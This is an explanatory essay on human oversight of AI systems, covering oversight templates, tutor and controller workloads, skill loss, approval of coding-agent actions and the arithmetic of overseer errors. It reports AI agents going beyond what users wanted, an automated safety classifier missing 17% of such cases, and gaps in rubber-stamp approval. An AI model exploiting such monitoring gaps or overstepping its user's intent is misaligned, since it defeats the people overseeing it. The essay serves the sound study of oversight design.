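*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, is the most detailed attempt to turn "human oversight" into specific jobs. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Its template requires an organisation to record who monitors what, how often, with which signals, and what those people can do about a problem. The researchers tried the template on four cases, including air traffic control.

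In that example, AI software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new flight paths. It can fail by creating a new conflict while solving another, or because it lacks information the controller has. Three layers of people oversee the software.

| Layer | Who | What they do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Accept, change or override a recommendation, or switch off a function | Continuously within each sector of airspace |
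| Systemic | Senior controllers, engineers and developers | Look for patterns of error and retrain or redesign the software | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents |
| Compliance | Auditors and safety officers | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend a system | At regular audits, and after incidents |

The layers suit different hazard windows. A controller who sees two odd recommendations in a shift can't tell that the software has been getting worse for a month, but an engineer with the combined logs can. However, the engineer's monthly review can't prevent a collision between two aircraft that are four minutes apart. Much of the systemic and compliance work is part-time monitoring, which works because the faults it targets develop slowly.

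The template also exposes vague responsibilities, as in a hiring example where two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But a company can fill in every box without showing that the arrangement works. The air traffic example sets no minimum share of bad recommendations that controllers must catch. Its main measures of performance are the number and severity of safety incidents, which are so rare that oversight could weaken for years before the count changed.

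Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that it is hard to test whether an arrangement meets the legal requirements. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI components interact, and that designers may have to set limits on these systems' actions before anyone uses them.

### What the work is like

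Two studies of people overseeing AI suggest why a legally required review can become superficial. In one of them, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists in four workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway and found it frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

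If a proper check takes a minute, a reviewer can cover only 20 of the 82 answers, so a random sample has about a 24% chance of including any particular mistake. Checking the answers most likely to be wrong improves those odds, provided the reviewer knows where the AI tends to make mistakes. The workshop participants asked for that knowledge, as well as clear responsibilities, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. The workshops led to 12 recommendations for interfaces, based partly on research into what makes work motivating.

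A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for a whole university term as they reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading. If every student had one conversation a week, the tutors' combined minimum of 40 reviews would cover at most about a quarter of them.

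The tutors found the job repetitive and felt cut off from the students. They also couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and the team used the comments to update the assistant only once. Late in the term, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples, which gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this if the overseer's interventions don't reach the system or the people it affects.

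Both studies examined how small groups of people experienced the work, using a task in which a missed error is seldom dangerous, so they don't show how many errors overseers catch. Still, an operator who believes that nobody acts on reports has little reason to write careful ones, and that could happen in a control room as easily as in a university.

### Keeping the ability to check

Article 26 requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they stay competent once the AI does the routine work. Gan and Gan analyse this problem with a mathematical model in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. While the checker works, improving it makes extra human skill less valuable, so an organisation that minimises its costs pays for less practice.

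| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The better checker leaves the organisation much worse prepared for a breakdown. The organisation starts retraining at once and narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods, but training can't catch errors people have already missed. These figures illustrate the model and don't describe a real organisation. They also depend on the assumption that the checker mostly replaces human skill, whereas some tools make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

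An organisation can compensate for lost skill by accepting more false alarms. Detecting 21.5% of errors with a 5% false alarm rate corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.86. At the same sensitivity, people would detect 50.6% of errors with a 20% false alarm rate. This is worthwhile if a false alarm requires a few minutes of extra review, but not if it shuts down a power station.

The model also shows how much skill to hold in reserve. Suppose people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training needs four periods to take effect. Existing skill declines three times before the training helps, so on the day the checker fails, an organisation needs about 37% more skill than the task demands (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

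The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the drop.

One remedy is to require recent practice. An American reactor operator who doesn't work enough shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty, and every operator takes an operating test each year. When regulators only encourage practice, it is harder to verify that people are doing it. After the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, a government audit in 2016 found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

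### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its user may approve each action, or let the agent run and look in occasionally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to stepping in when something looked wrong, which is closer to supervision. But the figures don't measure how many harmful actions either group missed.

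In a separate 2026 article about a mode that approves actions automatically, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. That rate doesn't show whether users approved requests without checking them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful. A user who refuses all five, along with 65 harmless requests that were clumsy or unnecessary, has the same 93% approval rate as a user who refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all five harmful ones. Only a test that includes requests known to be harmful can distinguish these users.

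The automatic mode uses a second AI model to block risky actions. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly exceed a quarter. The mode may well be better than a tired person who approves everything, but there was no comparable figure for people. The company advised against using it in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

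In their study of the tutors, Faas and colleagues draw on a distinction between people "in the loop", who must approve a step before the process can continue, and people "on the loop", who stand outside the process and can correct it. They argue that approval given routinely provides no oversight. This goes a little too far, since someone who approves nearly everything might still refuse a command to erase a disk. It is still a sound default for an assessor, who should not assume such a refusal without testing for it.

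Approvals also use up time that the agent was supposed to save. If five agents each ask for permission every two minutes and a careful answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends about 63% of their time answering requests. A programmer then faces the same queueing problems as a remote vehicle operator.

### When a human makes things worse

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that a human overseer can add more errors than they remove, especially if the system is already better than the person. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseers can introduce their own inaccuracies and biases.

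Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases. The overseer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs, but also mistakenly overrides a share f of the correct ones. The final error rate is:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The table assumes that the overseer corrects 60% of the system's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs.

| System's own error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases without the overseer | Errors with the overseer |
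|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 139 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 104 |

The same overseer halves the errors of a poor system but increases the errors of an excellent system tenfold. When a system has a 1% error rate, oversight reduces errors only if the overseer changes fewer than about 0.6% of the correct outputs to incorrect ones.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

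The main reply is that some errors do more harm than others. In the last row of the table, the overseer prevents six errors and adds about 100. That is still worthwhile if each prevented error would have done more than about 17 times as much harm as a mistaken override, as when an overseer prevents six patients from getting a fatal dose and delays 100 others by ten minutes. Also, most of the experiments concerned everyday decisions and didn't test situations the system wasn't designed for, which is where safety engineers most want a person.

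Organisations can also reduce the harm from mistaken interventions. They can let the overseer pause a case and send it to a second reviewer instead of replacing the system's answer immediately. They can also limit review to cases in which the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. Limiting review helps only if the system flags those cases correctly, so some random review is still necessary to find mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

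Another argument for human oversight is that people affected by a decision deserve someone who can explain it and take responsibility for it. That may justify having a person in charge even when accuracy doesn't improve. But it doesn't justify crediting that person with making the system safer, and it is unfair to blame them for harm they couldn't have prevented. The critics are right that a company shouldn't assume oversight makes a system safer. It has to measure both the errors people catch and the errors they introduce.

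### Which methods carry over

Methods for measuring how well people detect errors transfer well from physical systems to AI systems. Hit rates, false alarms, alert precision and dependence between checks mean the same for a reviewer of loan decisions as for a plant operator. Both also need the same number of test cases. To support a detection rate of 90% for one kind of error, a reviewer needs to catch 29 inserted errors of that kind in a row.

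Seeded test errors, like the fake weapons in baggage X-rays, also suit human oversight of AI systems, because a fake job application or agent command never has to take effect. Realistic errors are hard to invent, however, because AI systems can fail in ways that nobody thought to include.

Lessons about workload also apply to AI oversight, particularly when oversight is an extra task. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who runs the combat control system and, under their proposal, would also review AI-generated security alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Some of these alerts can never clear at sea. The proposed software would estimate how busy the technician is from the boat's own data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, and hold back minor alerts at busy times.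 Because the technician might over-trust this filter, the software would keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly require human review of some cases. The proposal hasn't been tested, and the link between the boat's data and the technician's performance remains a hypothesis.

Check intervals and response times are harder to transfer because they depend on a known hazard window. An agent that deletes a database may do all the damage in a second, so a check every half hour would not prevent it. A biased hiring system may reject people for years before anyone notices the bias.

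Designers can sometimes create a hazard window by delaying an action or making it reversible. If an agent's outgoing payments wait an hour and the user needs two minutes to cancel one, a check every half hour gives the user at least one chance to stop each mistaken payment. With the 90% detection rate from the earlier example, the user would stop at least nine in ten, compared with none if the payments went out immediately. Backups similarly give the user time to recover deleted files, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too.

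Whether a system can stop safely also depends on its task. Article 14 requires a halt in "a safe state", but some systems can't reach one just by stopping. A grading system can be paused for a few days, but aircraft already in the air still have to land if an air traffic control system stops. In Gaube and colleagues' example, many organisations therefore keep a basic backup system that is just good enough to land them all. The researchers also applied their template to automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, which adjusts the dose even while the user sleeps. The user can switch it off and dose by hand, but someone who switches it off and goes back to sleep may get no insulin.
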